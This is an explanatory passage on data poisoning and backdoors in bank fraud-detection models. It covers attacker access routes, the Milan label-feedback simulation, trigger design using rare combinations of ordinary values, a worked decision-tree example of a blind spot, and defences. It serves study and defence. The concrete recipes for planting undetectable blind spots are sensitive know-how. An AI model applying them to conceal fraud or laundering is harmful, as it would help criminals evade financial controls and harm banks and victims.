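# Data Poisoning and Hidden Blind Spots in Financial Detection Models

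## What is a poisoned blind spot in a financial detection model?

Banks, insurers and payment firms use detection models to screen transactions, claims and customers. These statistical models learn from past records, then score new cases for the risk of fraud, money laundering or sanctions breaches. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that such a model learns from or consults, to change how the model behaves. It can create a blind spot, which is a specific pattern of activity that the model should flag but scores as legitimate.

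Suppose a bank's fraud model catches nine frauds in ten but misses every fraudulent transfer that falls within a certain range of amounts and goes from a certain kind of business account to a certain kind of payee. Someone caused this without touching the bank's software, by arranging for the training data to contain many such transfers labeled "legitimate". The model learned from these examples to classify similar transfers as legitimate. It detects other kinds of fraud as well as it would have otherwise.

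By a rough estimate, about a third of the large banks under European supervision used AI for fraud detection in 2024. The estimate is based on the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the annex to *AI’s impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025). Ten banks in the annex's sample used AI for fraud detection, and they made up about 26% of all the large supervised banks that reported such a use in production. That implies about 38 of the 110 banks that reported for 2024, though the estimate rests on rounded figures and is now two years old. *AI’s impact on banking* also reports a strong rise in AI use between 2023 and 2024, including for fraud detection. More than 85% of the large supervised banks use AI in some form, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board. That figure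 includes uses such as coding help and contract review, and the speech gives no separate share for fraud detection.

### How a detection model is built and run

Developers start with features, which are numbers computed from a customer's history: how an amount compares with the customer's usual payments, how long ago the customer first paid this payee, and how many transfers left the account in the past hour. Each past transaction also needs a label, fraud or legitimate. Labels come from investigations that confirmed or dismissed a suspicion and from customers who reported missing money. A transaction that nobody investigated or complained about usually counts as legitimate, so the model learns about honest behaviour partly from transactions that were never confirmed to be honest.

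A training algorithm then looks for the rule that best reproduces the labels from the features. In workshops with 13 banks, Singh and colleagues found that the banks mainly used models built from decision trees, but also used neural networks, mostly for fraud detection. The ECB annex names gradient boosting as a typical technique. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

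In daily use, the model scores every new transaction. If the score is above the bank's alert threshold, a fraud investigator reviews the transaction. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also sends investigators more honest payments, so the choice depends partly on how many alerts they can handle.

Banks retrain their models from time to time on newer records because criminals change their methods and customers change their habits. None of the 13 banks let a model keep learning by itself after deployment, though reviewers did pass their findings back to improve it. Corrupted records therefore have no effect until the bank next retrains, when their effect becomes part of the model. Retraining also lets an attacker poison the model through label feedback, which is the use of a model's own past decisions, and the reviews they prompted, as labels for the next training round. The sample was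 small and the banks reported on their own practices, so these findings may not hold across the sector. Still, it is concerning that only a few of the banks reported effectively applying data management standards to their AI models.

### Measuring a detector when fraud is rare

The table shows invented but plausible results for one million transfers at the example bank, a thousand of them fraudulent. Ten of the frauds fit the pattern that the model has learned to ignore.

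| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud of the one shape | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All other fraud | 900 | 90 | 990 |
| Legitimate | 4,100 | 994,900 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless here. This model's accuracy is 99.58%. A model that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%, because it would be right about every legitimate transfer, and it would not stop a single fraud. Practitioners therefore use measures that keep the rare class in view:

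- Recall is the share of true frauds that the model flags: 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true frauds: 900 out of 5,000, or 18%. More than four alerts in five are false alarms.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the model flags by mistake: 4,100 out of 999,000, or about 0.4%.

A model can have a very low false positive rate and still have low precision. Honest transfers outnumber frauds by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alerts.

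Recall should reveal a blind spot, but it barely changes. If the model had caught nine of the ten hidden frauds, its recall would have been 90.9% instead of 90%. An ordinary month-to-month change in the mix of fraud could produce a gap of that size. Once the model is in service, criminals can also use the blind spot for more than ten transfers.

### Language models that look things up

Some financial firms now use a language model alongside the scoring model. Software searches a collection of documents for passages about a customer and adds them to the question, and the language model uses them to write its answer. Firms can use such a system for alert triage (deciding which alerts deserve an investigator's time), for checks on customers' identities and company ownership, and for adverse-media searches, which look for news reports linking a person or firm to crime. The retrieved documents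 and records that the model relies on are its grounding data. PYMNTS's *European Central Bank Gauges Lenders’ Risks From AI*, a February 2026 trade-press article that draws on a Thomson Reuters analysis, describes AI agents that gather and reconcile findings from sanctions lists, corporate registries and adverse-media databases for money-laundering investigations. It does not give the number of firms that do this.

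The spread of the practice is uncertain for another reason. No bank in the ECB's 2025 workshops had adopted generative AI for fraud detection, but *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, in The Brussels Times, reports a 2026 speech in which ECB president Christine Lagarde said that nearly nine in ten of the significant euro area banks use generative AI for some purpose, mostly with limited autonomy. A false document added to the grounding data can affect an answer as soon as the search retrieves it, without any retraining.

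### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

A fraudster who splits a payment or waits a few days so that an uncorrupted model misses it is using evasion, which changes the input, leaves the model as it was, and relies on a weakness the model already has. Data poisoning creates a new weakness in the model. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, places poisoning at the stage of training and updating. It places evasion at the deployment stage and gives small edits to a few features of a fraudulent transaction as one example.

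*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, separates poisoning attacks on availability, which disrupt the system for its legitimate users, from attacks on integrity, which let malicious activity escape detection while normal operation continues. An availability attack on a fraud model would raise its errors on all kinds of transactions, until honest customers could not pay their bills and the bank switched the model off. A money launderer would gain more from an attack that hides one pattern, because the bank would still have reason to trust the model and keep using it.

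The survey also gives the problem a mathematical form. Let D be the clean training records and D<sub>p</sub> the poisoned ones. Training picks the parameters θ* that minimise the loss, a number for how badly the model's outputs fit the labels, over D and D<sub>p</sub> together. An attacker who wants general damage picks the changes δ to the poisoned records, from a set Δ of permissible changes, so as to solve

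max<sub>δ∈Δ</sub> L(V, θ*), where θ* minimises ℒ(D ∪ D<sub>p</sub>, θ).

Here L is the model's loss on V, a set of clean test cases. The attacker's optimisation contains a second one, training the model, which the bank carries out itself in good faith. To attack a single pattern, the attacker replaces the outer goal with a narrower one, which is to make the model mislabel the chosen cases and treat everything else as before.

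A blind spot can take two forms in a model, and they leave different traces. In the first, poisoned records move the model's decision boundary. If each transaction is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, this boundary is the surface that separates the points the model flags from those it passes. Poisoned records can push the surface outwards, so that a region of activity that used to raise alerts is now classed as legitimate. The model then passes every transaction in that region, regardless of who sent it, and cases close to the old boundary are the first to cross. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks in which successive rounds of retraining gradually move the boundary of a credit or fraud model in this way.

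A backdoor is a blind spot tied to a trigger pattern, a combination of feature values or wording that the corrupted model has learned to treat as legitimate. The training data links the pattern so strongly with the label "legitimate" that it outweighs other signs of fraud, even for a transaction that would otherwise lie far inside the suspicious region. Without the pattern, the model behaves almost exactly as an uncorrupted one would. The attacker must therefore act twice, first planting the backdoor during training and later sending transactions that carry the trigger pattern. In images, a backdoor is easy to distinguish from a shifted boundary because the trigger may be a small patch unrelated to the rest of the picture. The distinction is less clear in a table of transactions, because a trigger pattern made of amounts and account types is itself a small region of the feature space, and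 a narrow enough shift of the boundary may have the same effect.

Researchers report two numbers for a backdoor, and neither is very informative without the other. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger pattern, and attack success rate is the share of inputs with the pattern that the model classifies as the attacker wants. If the model in the table has a backdoor for the one shape, its clean recall is 900 out of 990, or 90.9%, and the attack success rate is 100%.

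### From spam filters to finance

Research in this area began with email spam filters. Researchers were studying attacks on them by 2004, at first mostly evasion, and Cinà and colleagues trace poisoning to security software of the same decade. In 2017, Gu and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor in image classifiers with a model that read street signs correctly unless a sign had a small sticker on it. Most research since then has also focused on images. Work on tabular and financial data came later, and there is less of it, but the 2026 survey by Zeng and colleagues lists several kinds of attack. These include corrupted labels in fraud detection, disguised records in compliance models, and triggers planted in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of customer data.

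Poisoning also happens outside laboratories. Cinà and colleagues cite cases including Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. Neither case involved a financial detection model.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Poisoning experiments differ in how much they assume in the attacker's favour, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing those assumptions. An attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the model and its internal settings, and the particular cases the attacker wants misclassified. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows all of these. Cinà and colleagues concede that this assumption does not always match practice, but defend it as a worst case that is useful for judging defences. At a bank, an attacker with this much knowledge would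 be a well-placed insider.

An attacker with partial knowledge collects similar data, trains a surrogate model to imitate the real one, designs the poison against the surrogate, and relies on it also working against the real model. Most poisoning experiments that withhold the real model use this method. An attacker with no inside knowledge can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, much as a customer learns which payments the bank blocks.

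Control over the data is a separate limit on an attacker, and in finance it is often the tighter one. Someone who controls records can add or alter transactions in the training data, but may be unable to change their labels. Anyone with an account has a little of this power, since ordinary payments end up in the bank's history. If only the records change and the labels stay correct, this is called a clean-label attack. Someone who controls labels can mark real frauds as legitimate without altering any transactions. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% of the training set as a small share of poison, but for the bank in the example that would mean 100,000 transfers. Only about a thousand of the bank's million transfers are labeled as confirmed fraud, so a few dozen wrong fraud labels could have a disproportionate effect.

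Whoever runs the training process has the most control. Most banks in the ECB's sample built their fraud models in-house, but some worked with outside providers. A provider that trains the whole model can use data the bank never sees. Its only real constraint is that the finished model must do well enough on the bank's own validation data for the bank to accept it.

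## How do corrupted records get into the training data?

Few attackers can edit a bank's training data directly. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) notes that organisations usually keep this data confidential and well protected. Retraining weakens this protection, because live inputs, including criminals' own payments, can end up in the next training set. People who work for the bank, supply it or train models jointly with it can corrupt the data in other ways, which usually give them more control over the labels.

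### Payments that the model misses

Label feedback requires the least access, since anyone who can make a payment can use it. A criminal sends money from their own account or from one they have taken over. If the model misses the payment and nobody complains, the bank later trains the model on it as an example of a legitimate payment.

The criminal does not control the label. If the model flags the payment and an investigator confirms the fraud, training on the record helps the model detect similar payments. A criminal who has only an account therefore has to start with a weakness the model already has, and can at best widen it.

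Complaints are another obstacle, because victims of payment fraud tend to notice missing money, and the bank can then correct the label. Money laundering usually has no such victim. The sender and recipient both want the transfer to go through, so a missed case may keep its wrong label for years. Some customers also have a little direct influence on labels, because banks often ask the account holder to confirm a suspicious payment, and someone who is part of the scheme will confirm it.

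### Analysts who close alerts

When investigators close an alert, they record a disposition, their verdict on whether the case was fraud or a false alarm. An insider who dismisses a real fraud lets the money through and adds a wrong label to the training data. The insider can do this with frauds that the model currently catches, which can create a blind spot where the model used to work well.

A handful of wrong verdicts may be enough to corrupt the labels for a rare pattern. At the example bank in the previous section, only ten of a million transfers were frauds that fit the hidden pattern. If the model had flagged all ten and one analyst had dismissed them, the next training set would contain no correctly labeled example of that pattern. An overworked analyst who dismissed such alerts out of habit would produce the same labels.

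The corrupted fraud labels in Zeng and colleagues' survey are random. They are a poor guide to what an insider could do, because an insider would choose which alerts to dismiss.

### Data, models and updates from other firms

Banks supplement their own records with outside data, such as lists of accounts linked to fraud or records pooled with other institutions. Whoever writes these outside records controls their content and labels, and the receiving bank often has no customer file to check them against. An attacker would need access to the supplier or another member of the pool, and the bank does not manage the security of either.

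A supplier that delivers a finished model can insert a backdoor without corrupting the bank's data. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tests this with models that read the sequence of a customer's transactions. The attack replaces a clean model with a poisoned one that works as before on uncontaminated data. In the versions hardest to uncover, the attacker either added a separate step that recognises poisoned inputs while the model is in use or hid the change in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. According to the paper, backdoors are harder to insert here than in image models, partly because firms check such systems systematically. The attacker must also be able to swap the model, so only the vendor, the staff who install the model, and anyone who has broken into the systems of either can use this route.

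Pretrained models carry a similar risk. A bank may take a model that another firm trained on general data and adapt it to its own customers. The bank's version then inherits what the original learned, including any backdoor that survives the adaptation.

In federated training, banks share model updates but not customer records, so the coordinator cannot inspect the data behind an update. A dishonest member, or an intruder in an honest member's systems, can send an update that no real data would have produced. According to Zeng and colleagues, some attacks push a shared credit or fraud model in the same direction every round, so that small changes add up. Others imitate simple statistics of honest updates to pass the coordinator's checks. The survey also lists attacks on vertical federated learning, a variant in which each institution holds different information about the same customers. An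 attacker can plant a trigger pattern in this setting without changing any labels. Few criminals control a bank, but one who broke into a small member with weak security could expose all the others.

### A simulated attack on an Italian bank's models

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed test of label feedback. The researchers, from Politecnico di Milano, believed theirs was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection.

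The study used real transfers from an Italian bank. Its main dataset had 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. About 1% were frauds, nearly all of them synthetic because the bank's data contained few real ones. The team generated the synthetic frauds with a procedure that banking experts had validated.

The team attacked six detection models. Three were fairly simple: a logistic regression, a support vector machine with a flat decision boundary, and a small neural network. Two others combined many decision trees, one as a random forest and the other using XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting. The sixth was an "active learning" system that paired the random forest with a neural network for spotting unusual records. In ordinary tests, all six caught more than 90% of frauds, but they also flagged between 4% and 9% of legitimate transfers, probably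 far more than a bank could investigate. The team had tuned the models to flag transfers readily, which made the attacker's task harder.

In each run, the attacker had gained control of thirty customers' online banking through malware or phishing. The attacker could choose the number, size and timing of the transfers but could not set labels. The attacker also could not set most features, because the bank computes them from each new transfer and the customer's history.

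The attack worked in rounds. The attacker studied each victim's past payments and prepared transfers that resembled them. The attacker then scored these transfers on a surrogate model, which rejected about nine in ten when the attacker had limited knowledge of the bank's model. The attacker submitted the rest to the bank. If the bank's model flagged a transfer, the bank froze the account and the attack on that victim ended. Otherwise, the bank stored the transfer as legitimate and used it in the next retraining, after which the attacker tried to steal more. The simulation covered two months, and the bank retrained every week or every two weeks.

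Paladini and colleagues tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker with no knowledge of the model had only some of the victims' past payments and an older dataset for training the surrogate. With partial knowledge, the attacker also knew the model's features and retraining schedule. With full knowledge, the attacker had an exact copy of the model. The table shows the results when the model was retrained every two weeks. "Limited knowledge" combines the first two levels. Theft is the total stolen from thirty victims, averaged over three runs, and the ranges cover strategies from cautious to greedy.

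| Model | Victims eventually protected, limited knowledge | Theft, limited knowledge | Theft, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84–91% | €42,000–105,000 | €265,000–347,000 |
| Active learning | 83–90% | €47,000–63,000 | €213,000–328,000 |
| XGBoost | 62–77% | €117,000–265,000 | €363,000–468,000 |
| Neural network | 54–80% | €218,000–310,000 | €461,000–555,000 |
| Support vector machine | 57–67% | €187,000–350,000 | €836,000–1,029,000 |
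| Logistic regression | 53–70% | €188,000–388,000 | €362,000–871,000 |

When attackers had limited knowledge, the models eventually protected between 53% and 91% of victims, but often too late. The median time until a model flagged a fraudulent transfer was about 3 to 16 days, depending on the model and the strategy, and average theft ranged from €41,995 to €388,342.

The attacker with full knowledge was never caught, because it had an exact copy of the model and could test every transfer on it, then submit only those that passed. The amounts stolen are more informative, since they show how much an attacker could steal undetected under each model. The support vector machine let through about three times as much as the random forest.

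Attackers with partial knowledge did not consistently do better than attackers with none, so a bank may gain little from keeping its features and retraining schedule secret. But even the attacker with "no knowledge" trained the surrogate model on data from the same bank, from two years earlier, and a real outsider would struggle to get data that good. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker whose data had a different distribution.

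The simulation also leaves out complaints from victims, so only the detection model can end an attack. In the worst limited-knowledge case, the attacker took an average of about €13,000 per victim, and most people would notice such a loss well within two months. A complaint would stop further theft and lead the bank to relabel the earlier transfers as fraud, and the next retraining would then teach the model to catch similar ones. The results therefore fit a bank whose customers rarely look at their accounts, and they probably overstate how long this kind of attack could last at other banks.

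### How much of the theft came from retraining?

Each successful transfer in the experiment evaded the current model and then poisoned the next training set by entering it with the wrong label. Paladini and colleagues did not run the same attack against a model that never retrains, so their results cannot show how much of the theft was due to poisoning.

The thefts grew from week to week, by an average of between 21% and 128% when the attacker had limited knowledge. The team attributes this growth to the poisoned model, but it could have other causes. The attacker planned to take more in each round anyway, and the attack continued only against customers on whom earlier frauds had succeeded. The model may have been weakest for these customers from the start.

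The customers' histories could also have had an effect. The bank computes features such as the average amount sent to a payee over the past 30 days, and whether the payee is new. Once a fraudulent transfer goes through, the criminal's account is no longer a new payee and the customer's average may rise. The next fraud then looks more normal, even if the model has not changed.

If retraining were the main cause, more frequent retraining should help the attacker. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between retraining every week and every two weeks, with one clear exception. An attacker with full knowledge stole between €728,843 and €913,697 against the neural network under weekly retraining, almost double the amount under the slower schedule. However, weekly retraining also gave this attacker more rounds in which to steal.

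The same problem affects Ventura's *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a follow-up master's thesis from the same university. Ventura simulated attacks on fifteen customers and eight detection models, with an attacker who controlled more features. When the attacker had full knowledge, thefts from domestic victims were 3.8 to 5.7 times as high with weekly retraining as with retraining every two weeks. Ventura attributes this to faster poisoning. But the attacker struck once per retraining round, so weekly retraining also meant twice as many attacks, and the attacker tried to take more each time.

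Another of Ventura's scenarios comes closer to separating the two effects. In it, the attacker did not know the bank's retraining schedule and always followed a weekly schedule. The amount stolen from domestic victims hardly depended on how often the bank retrained. With the random forest, losses were €1.66 million when the bank retrained weekly and €1.53 million when it retrained every two weeks, while losses with six of the eight models were somewhat higher under the slower schedule. This suggests that the pace of the attacks mattered more than the pace of retraining. It does not rule out poisoning, because both versions of each model eventually trained on the missed frauds.

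Ventura's amounts are hard to take literally. The largest total, more than €11 million in eight weeks, would work out to at least €750,000 per victim at a bank where the average transfer was under €1,800. The comparisons between schedules are more useful than the totals.

A better experiment would run the same attack against a frozen model and a retrained one, and update the customers' histories in both cases. The difference in the amount stolen would then show the effect of retraining. Until someone does this, it would be a mistake to quote the €388,342 figure as the cost of poisoned training data, because it measures the damage from a whole campaign of fraud.

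### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence that relies on attackers being unable to imitate a victim perfectly. An attacker can copy the victim's usual amounts and hours, but must send the money to a different account and often connects from a different device.

At each retraining, the bank picks random legitimate transfers and turns them into artificial frauds. It keeps the amount and time, changes details such as the payee and the internet connection, and labels the result as fraud. It then scores these artificial frauds with a preliminary version of the model, keeps the ones the model misses, and puts them in the training data in place of the original transfers. After a final round of training, the model should recognise frauds that imitate legitimate transfers in this way before a real attacker tries one.

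The table shows how average theft changed, compared with the same model without the defence.

| Model | Attacker with no knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| Active learning | −6% | −56% | −24% |
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −86% | −73% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% |

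XGBoost gained the most, and in four of its six limited-knowledge tests the attacker stole nothing. The active learning system gained the least, and theft from it rose by 32% with one strategy. An attacker with full knowledge also had a copy of the improved model, so they still went undetected, but they found fewer transfers that would pass.

The defence also raised false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. The example bank in the previous section had 4,100 false alerts, so the same increase would give its investigators roughly 550 to 3,400 more to review. That may be acceptable for XGBoost, where the gain was large, but it is harder to justify for the active learning system.

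The defence worked mostly by stopping the attacker's first attempts, and was less good at catching transfers once an early one had gone through. In one test of the support vector machine, total theft fell by 68%, but the remaining theft grew three times as fast from week to week as it had without the defence. Paladini and colleagues interpret such cases as a sign that the model adapts to the attacker after the first success. That may be right, but the model left only four of the ninety victims across the three runs unprotected, so a few accounts could have driven the growth rate.

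Two assumptions limit how far a bank can rely on these results. The defence needs training data that is clean at the start, so it cannot repair a model that is already poisoned. The bank must also know roughly how the attacker will behave. In this study the same team designed both the attack and the defence, and it left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. The defence did clearly better than two existing methods, anomaly detection and a form of adversarial training developed for images, which did not consistently help against this attack.

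### Can an attacker inject enough transactions?

Some researchers doubt that label feedback is a practical route. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue that payment systems process so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters would find it extremely hard to inject enough to affect training. One of the team works at Worldline, a payments company. The paper doesn't test this claim with an experiment, but it gives several reasons to think that attacks on fraud models are expensive. Criminals pay for stolen cards, and automatic checks limit how often they can use each one. Investigators may also block a card after the model has let a payment through, so a criminal cannot be sure that an apparent success will last.

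The Milan experiment at first seems to refute the objection. The missed frauds made up only 0.011% to 0.024% of all transfers in the limited-knowledge tests. Given the size of the dataset, that is about 55 to 114 transfers per run, or two to four per victim, which a small criminal group could manage.

But the dataset was also small. If the effect of poisoning depends on its share of the training data, an attacker targeting a bank that trains on 100 million transfers would need 11,500 to 24,000 missed frauds to have the same effect. At two to four per victim, that means taking over about 6,300 accounts and using many of them for weeks without raising an alert. Lunghi and colleagues are probably right that this is beyond most criminals. It is also unclear whether the share in the Milan experiment was large enough to change the model much, because the experiment did not separate poisoning from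 evasion.

For a narrow blind spot, though, the total share of poisoned records may matter less than their number relative to correctly labeled frauds of the same pattern. A hundred missed frauds make little difference among a million varied transfers, but they might outweigh ten confirmed frauds if all 110 share one pattern. The Milan experiment does not resolve this either. Its attacker imitated thirty different customers, which spread the poisoned records over many patterns, and the team always used thirty victims and the same bank's data. The next section covers experiments that concentrate the poison on one pattern.

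Lunghi and colleagues concede that frequent retraining can give recent data a disproportionate influence, so an attacker may need fewer transactions than the total volume suggests. The models in the Milan experiment favored recent transfers only moderately, giving the oldest ones in the four-month dataset about half the weight of the newest. A bank that trained only on its latest month of data would give an attacker a much bigger advantage.

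The objection applies to criminals who can only make payments. It applies much less to an insider, who may need only a few dozen wrong labels, and not at all to a vendor who supplies the whole model. Banks concerned about poisoning should probably worry about insiders and vendors first, even though researchers have tested attacks by outsiders in more detail.

### Real incidents

No confirmed case of training-data poisoning at a bank, insurer or payment firm seems to be on public record. Paladini et al. and Lunghi et al. cite none and rely on simulations and argument.

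The closest real example comes from spam filtering. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in an experiment that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a widely used filter, useless. A more focused attack stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. One percent is at least forty times the share of transfers poisoned in the limited-knowledge tests in Milan. For the example bank, it would be 10,000 transfers.

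Spammers have tried something similar outside the laboratory. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google security researcher, describes organised groups that reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam" in the hope that the filter would learn from these reports and let more of their messages through.

This shows that criminals will try to poison a model when doing so takes little money or effort. It is weaker evidence about whether they would succeed at a bank. An email user can change a label with one click, and a spammer can open many accounts at little cost. A fraudster has to spend money or effort to obtain each account, has to get real payments past a detection model, and usually cannot label them.

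The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that banks are safe. A successful attack leaves payments that the bank believes are legitimate, so there may be nothing to prompt an investigation. A bank that discovered an attack would have good reasons to keep it quiet. It might also be unable to prove that anyone had corrupted the data on purpose, because a fraud the bank simply missed leaves the same wrong label in the training data as one planted to mislead the model.

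## How can a detector miss one pattern and stay accurate on the rest?

Once corrupted records are in the training set, the training algorithm treats them like any others. To find the parameters θ*, it minimises a plain sum of losses over clean and poisoned records:

θ* = argmin<sub>θ</sub> [ Σ<sub>clean</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x), y) + Σ<sub>poisoned</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x), y) ]

Here x is a record, y is its label, f<sub>θ</sub>(x) is the model's output for x, and ℓ is the loss on that record. All records count equally unless the bank weights some more heavily.

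A backdoor works if the trained model meets two conditions. Let θ<sub>0</sub> be the parameters the bank would have got from training on the clean records alone, and let T(x) be the record x with the trigger pattern added.

- On ordinary inputs, the output hardly changes: f<sub>θ*</sub>(x) ≈ f<sub>θ0</sub>(x).
- On frauds with the trigger pattern, the model gives the label the attacker chose: f<sub>θ*</sub>(T(x)) = "legitimate".

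Clean performance is a rough measure of the first condition, and attack success rate measures the second. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacker's first goal more strictly, as a correct label for every clean record. No fraud model achieves that even without an attack, so it is more useful here to compare the poisoned model with the uncorrupted one.

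An attacker can change how a model treats one pattern with little effect on its accuracy elsewhere, because training minimizes a loss summed over individual records. If only a handful of clean records resemble the poisoned ones, the algorithm can fit the poisoned ones while making only a few extra errors among a million records. The model must also be flexible enough to treat records with that pattern differently from otherwise similar records.

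Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes a small experiment with two simple models and an invented dataset of online orders. Planting a backdoor took 21 poisoned records in a linear regression but only 12 in a support vector machine, whose boundary could bend around exceptions. When 100 records were designed to do general damage instead, the linear regression's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 56%, while the support vector machine's fell only from 95% to 81.5%. The more flexible model contained the damage better, and that ability also makes a narrow blind spot possible.

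### Forty records in a million

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a single decision tree. A tree sorts records through a series of tests on their features, and the final groups are called leaves. A new transaction's score is the share of frauds among the training records in its leaf.

Suppose a bank trains a decision tree on 1,000,000 records, of which 2,000 are frauds, and the tree catches 1,800 of the frauds. The bank raises an alert when more than 50% of the records in a leaf are frauds. One leaf holds 400 records, and 300 of them are frauds. Four of the 400 records share a rare pattern, and three of those four are frauds. Someone then adds 40 records with the same pattern to the training data, all labeled "legitimate".

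| | Records | Frauds | Share of frauds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole leaf, before | 400 | 300 | 75% | Alert |
| The rare pattern within it, before | 4 | 3 | 75% | Alert |
| The rare pattern, after | 44 | 3 | 6.8% | No alert |
| Rest of the leaf, after | 396 | 297 | 75% | Alert |

Before the attack, splitting on the pattern would not help the tree separate fraud from honest payments, because the share of frauds is 75% both with and without the pattern. Four records may also be too few to form a leaf, because developers often set a minimum leaf size to stop a tree from fitting accidents in the data.

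The forty records remove both obstacles. There are now 44 records with the pattern, and their fraud rate is very different from that of the rest of the leaf. Splitting them off reduces the tree's errors, so the training algorithm makes the split. The tree now passes the three frauds, and it will pass any later fraud that has the pattern and would have landed in this leaf.

Most of the forty records are needed to make the pattern large enough for the tree to learn. If the tree already had a separate leaf for the pattern, three added records would lower the share of frauds in that leaf to three in seven, below the alert threshold. If the tree never split the pattern off, even all forty would not prevent an alert. The leaf containing the pattern would hold 300 frauds among 440 records, or 68%, and would still raise an alert for every record in it.

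The tree now catches 1,797 of the 2,000 frauds, so recall falls from 90.00% to 89.85%. The forty records make up 0.004% of the training data.

The labels on the forty records could all be correct, since someone could arrange legitimate payments that fit the pattern. The three frauds also keep their correct labels. An auditor who checked every label against the facts might find no errors, even though the pattern would be unusually common among legitimate records.

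A production model is usually more complicated than one tree. In gradient boosting, each tree corrects only part of the remaining error, so one split rarely decides the score. The same principle applies, but the poisoned records have to influence enough trees to bring the total score below the alert threshold. Forty is an invented number, and the real one depends on the model's settings.

### Rare combinations of ordinary values

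An attacker could choose a trigger pattern that no honest record has, such as an amount outside the normal range. The model would learn it quickly because no clean record contradicts it. But a simple check for outliers might remove the poisoned records, and some features don't allow such values. An account type, for example, must be on the bank's list. The criminal must also be able to send real payments with the pattern later, and an absurd value could get those payments blocked for other reasons.

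A rare combination of ordinary values avoids these problems. Suppose the amount, account type and hour of a payment are each common but almost never occur together. Each value appears separately in thousands of clean records, including some frauds, so the model does not learn to treat any one value as a sign that a payment is legitimate. It can fit the poisoned records only by learning the combination. Payments with just one or two of the values then get almost the same scores as before, so performance on clean data barely changes.

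Pleiter and colleagues compared the two approaches in a study revised in 2025. They used four public datasets, on loans, forest cover, particle physics and astronomy. They attacked three transformer models, which are neural networks that learn how features relate to each other, and repeated the attacks on XGBoost and another neural network. The attacker could read the training data and alter part of it, but did not know the model's design or parameters.

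When the attack used a value outside the normal range, its success rate came close to 100% in almost every test, and poisoning 3% of the records was enough even with the least effective feature. The success rate also came close to 100% in most cases when the attack used a combination of three common values that no clean record shared, at poisoning rates of up to 3%. The exception was one transformer on the astronomy data, where the success rate averaged 90%. Accuracy on clean records stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model in every test.

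When the researchers used a feature's lowest or highest value in the data, poisoning 0.4% of the records was usually enough. The more ordinary pattern could require several times as many poisoned records, but it gives the attacker a better chance of avoiding notice.

The results for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, matter most for banks. Attacks using the combination of ordinary values reached a 100% success rate against it with little poisoned data, including on the loan data. Attacks that left all labels correct also worked in most tests, but on the loan and physics data they needed about twice the poisoning rate of attacks with false labels.

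A high attack success rate on the physics data doesn't measure the effect of poisoning alone. The common values used as the trigger already made an unpoisoned model predict the attacker's chosen class in most cases, so the success rate partly reflects evasion, meaning changes to a record that would fool a clean model too. A better measure would subtract the success rate of the same pattern on a clean model. This matters in fraud detection, where overwriting an incriminating value may be enough to make a payment look innocent.

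### Poisoning a whole group

Poisoning can create a blind spot without an artificial trigger. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) corrupted a model's behaviour on a naturally occurring group of similar records. At a bank, the group might be recently opened accounts of one kind of business. A criminal would only need an account in that group and would not have to alter the payment. Other criminals with similar accounts would also benefit, without knowing about the attack.

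The attack is narrower than general sabotage but broader than an attack on a few known cases. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes the target as a distribution of records rather than isolated points. This suits a money launderer, who may know what sort of account they will use next year but not the details of each transfer.

Jagielski and colleagues measure an attack's success with two quantities. Target damage is the rise in the error rate on the chosen group, compared with a model trained on clean data, and collateral damage is the same rise for everyone else. The attacker wants target damage to be large and collateral damage to be close to zero. Both are measured on records the model did not see in training, so an attack succeeds only if the model also makes more errors on new members of the group.

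Their test on tabular data used UCI Adult, a dataset of nearly 49,000 people for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. The model, a small neural network, was 83.7% accurate without an attack. The attacker had similar data but not the actual training records. An algorithm sorted people into 100 clusters, and the attacker added records that resembled members of one cluster but had the wrong label.

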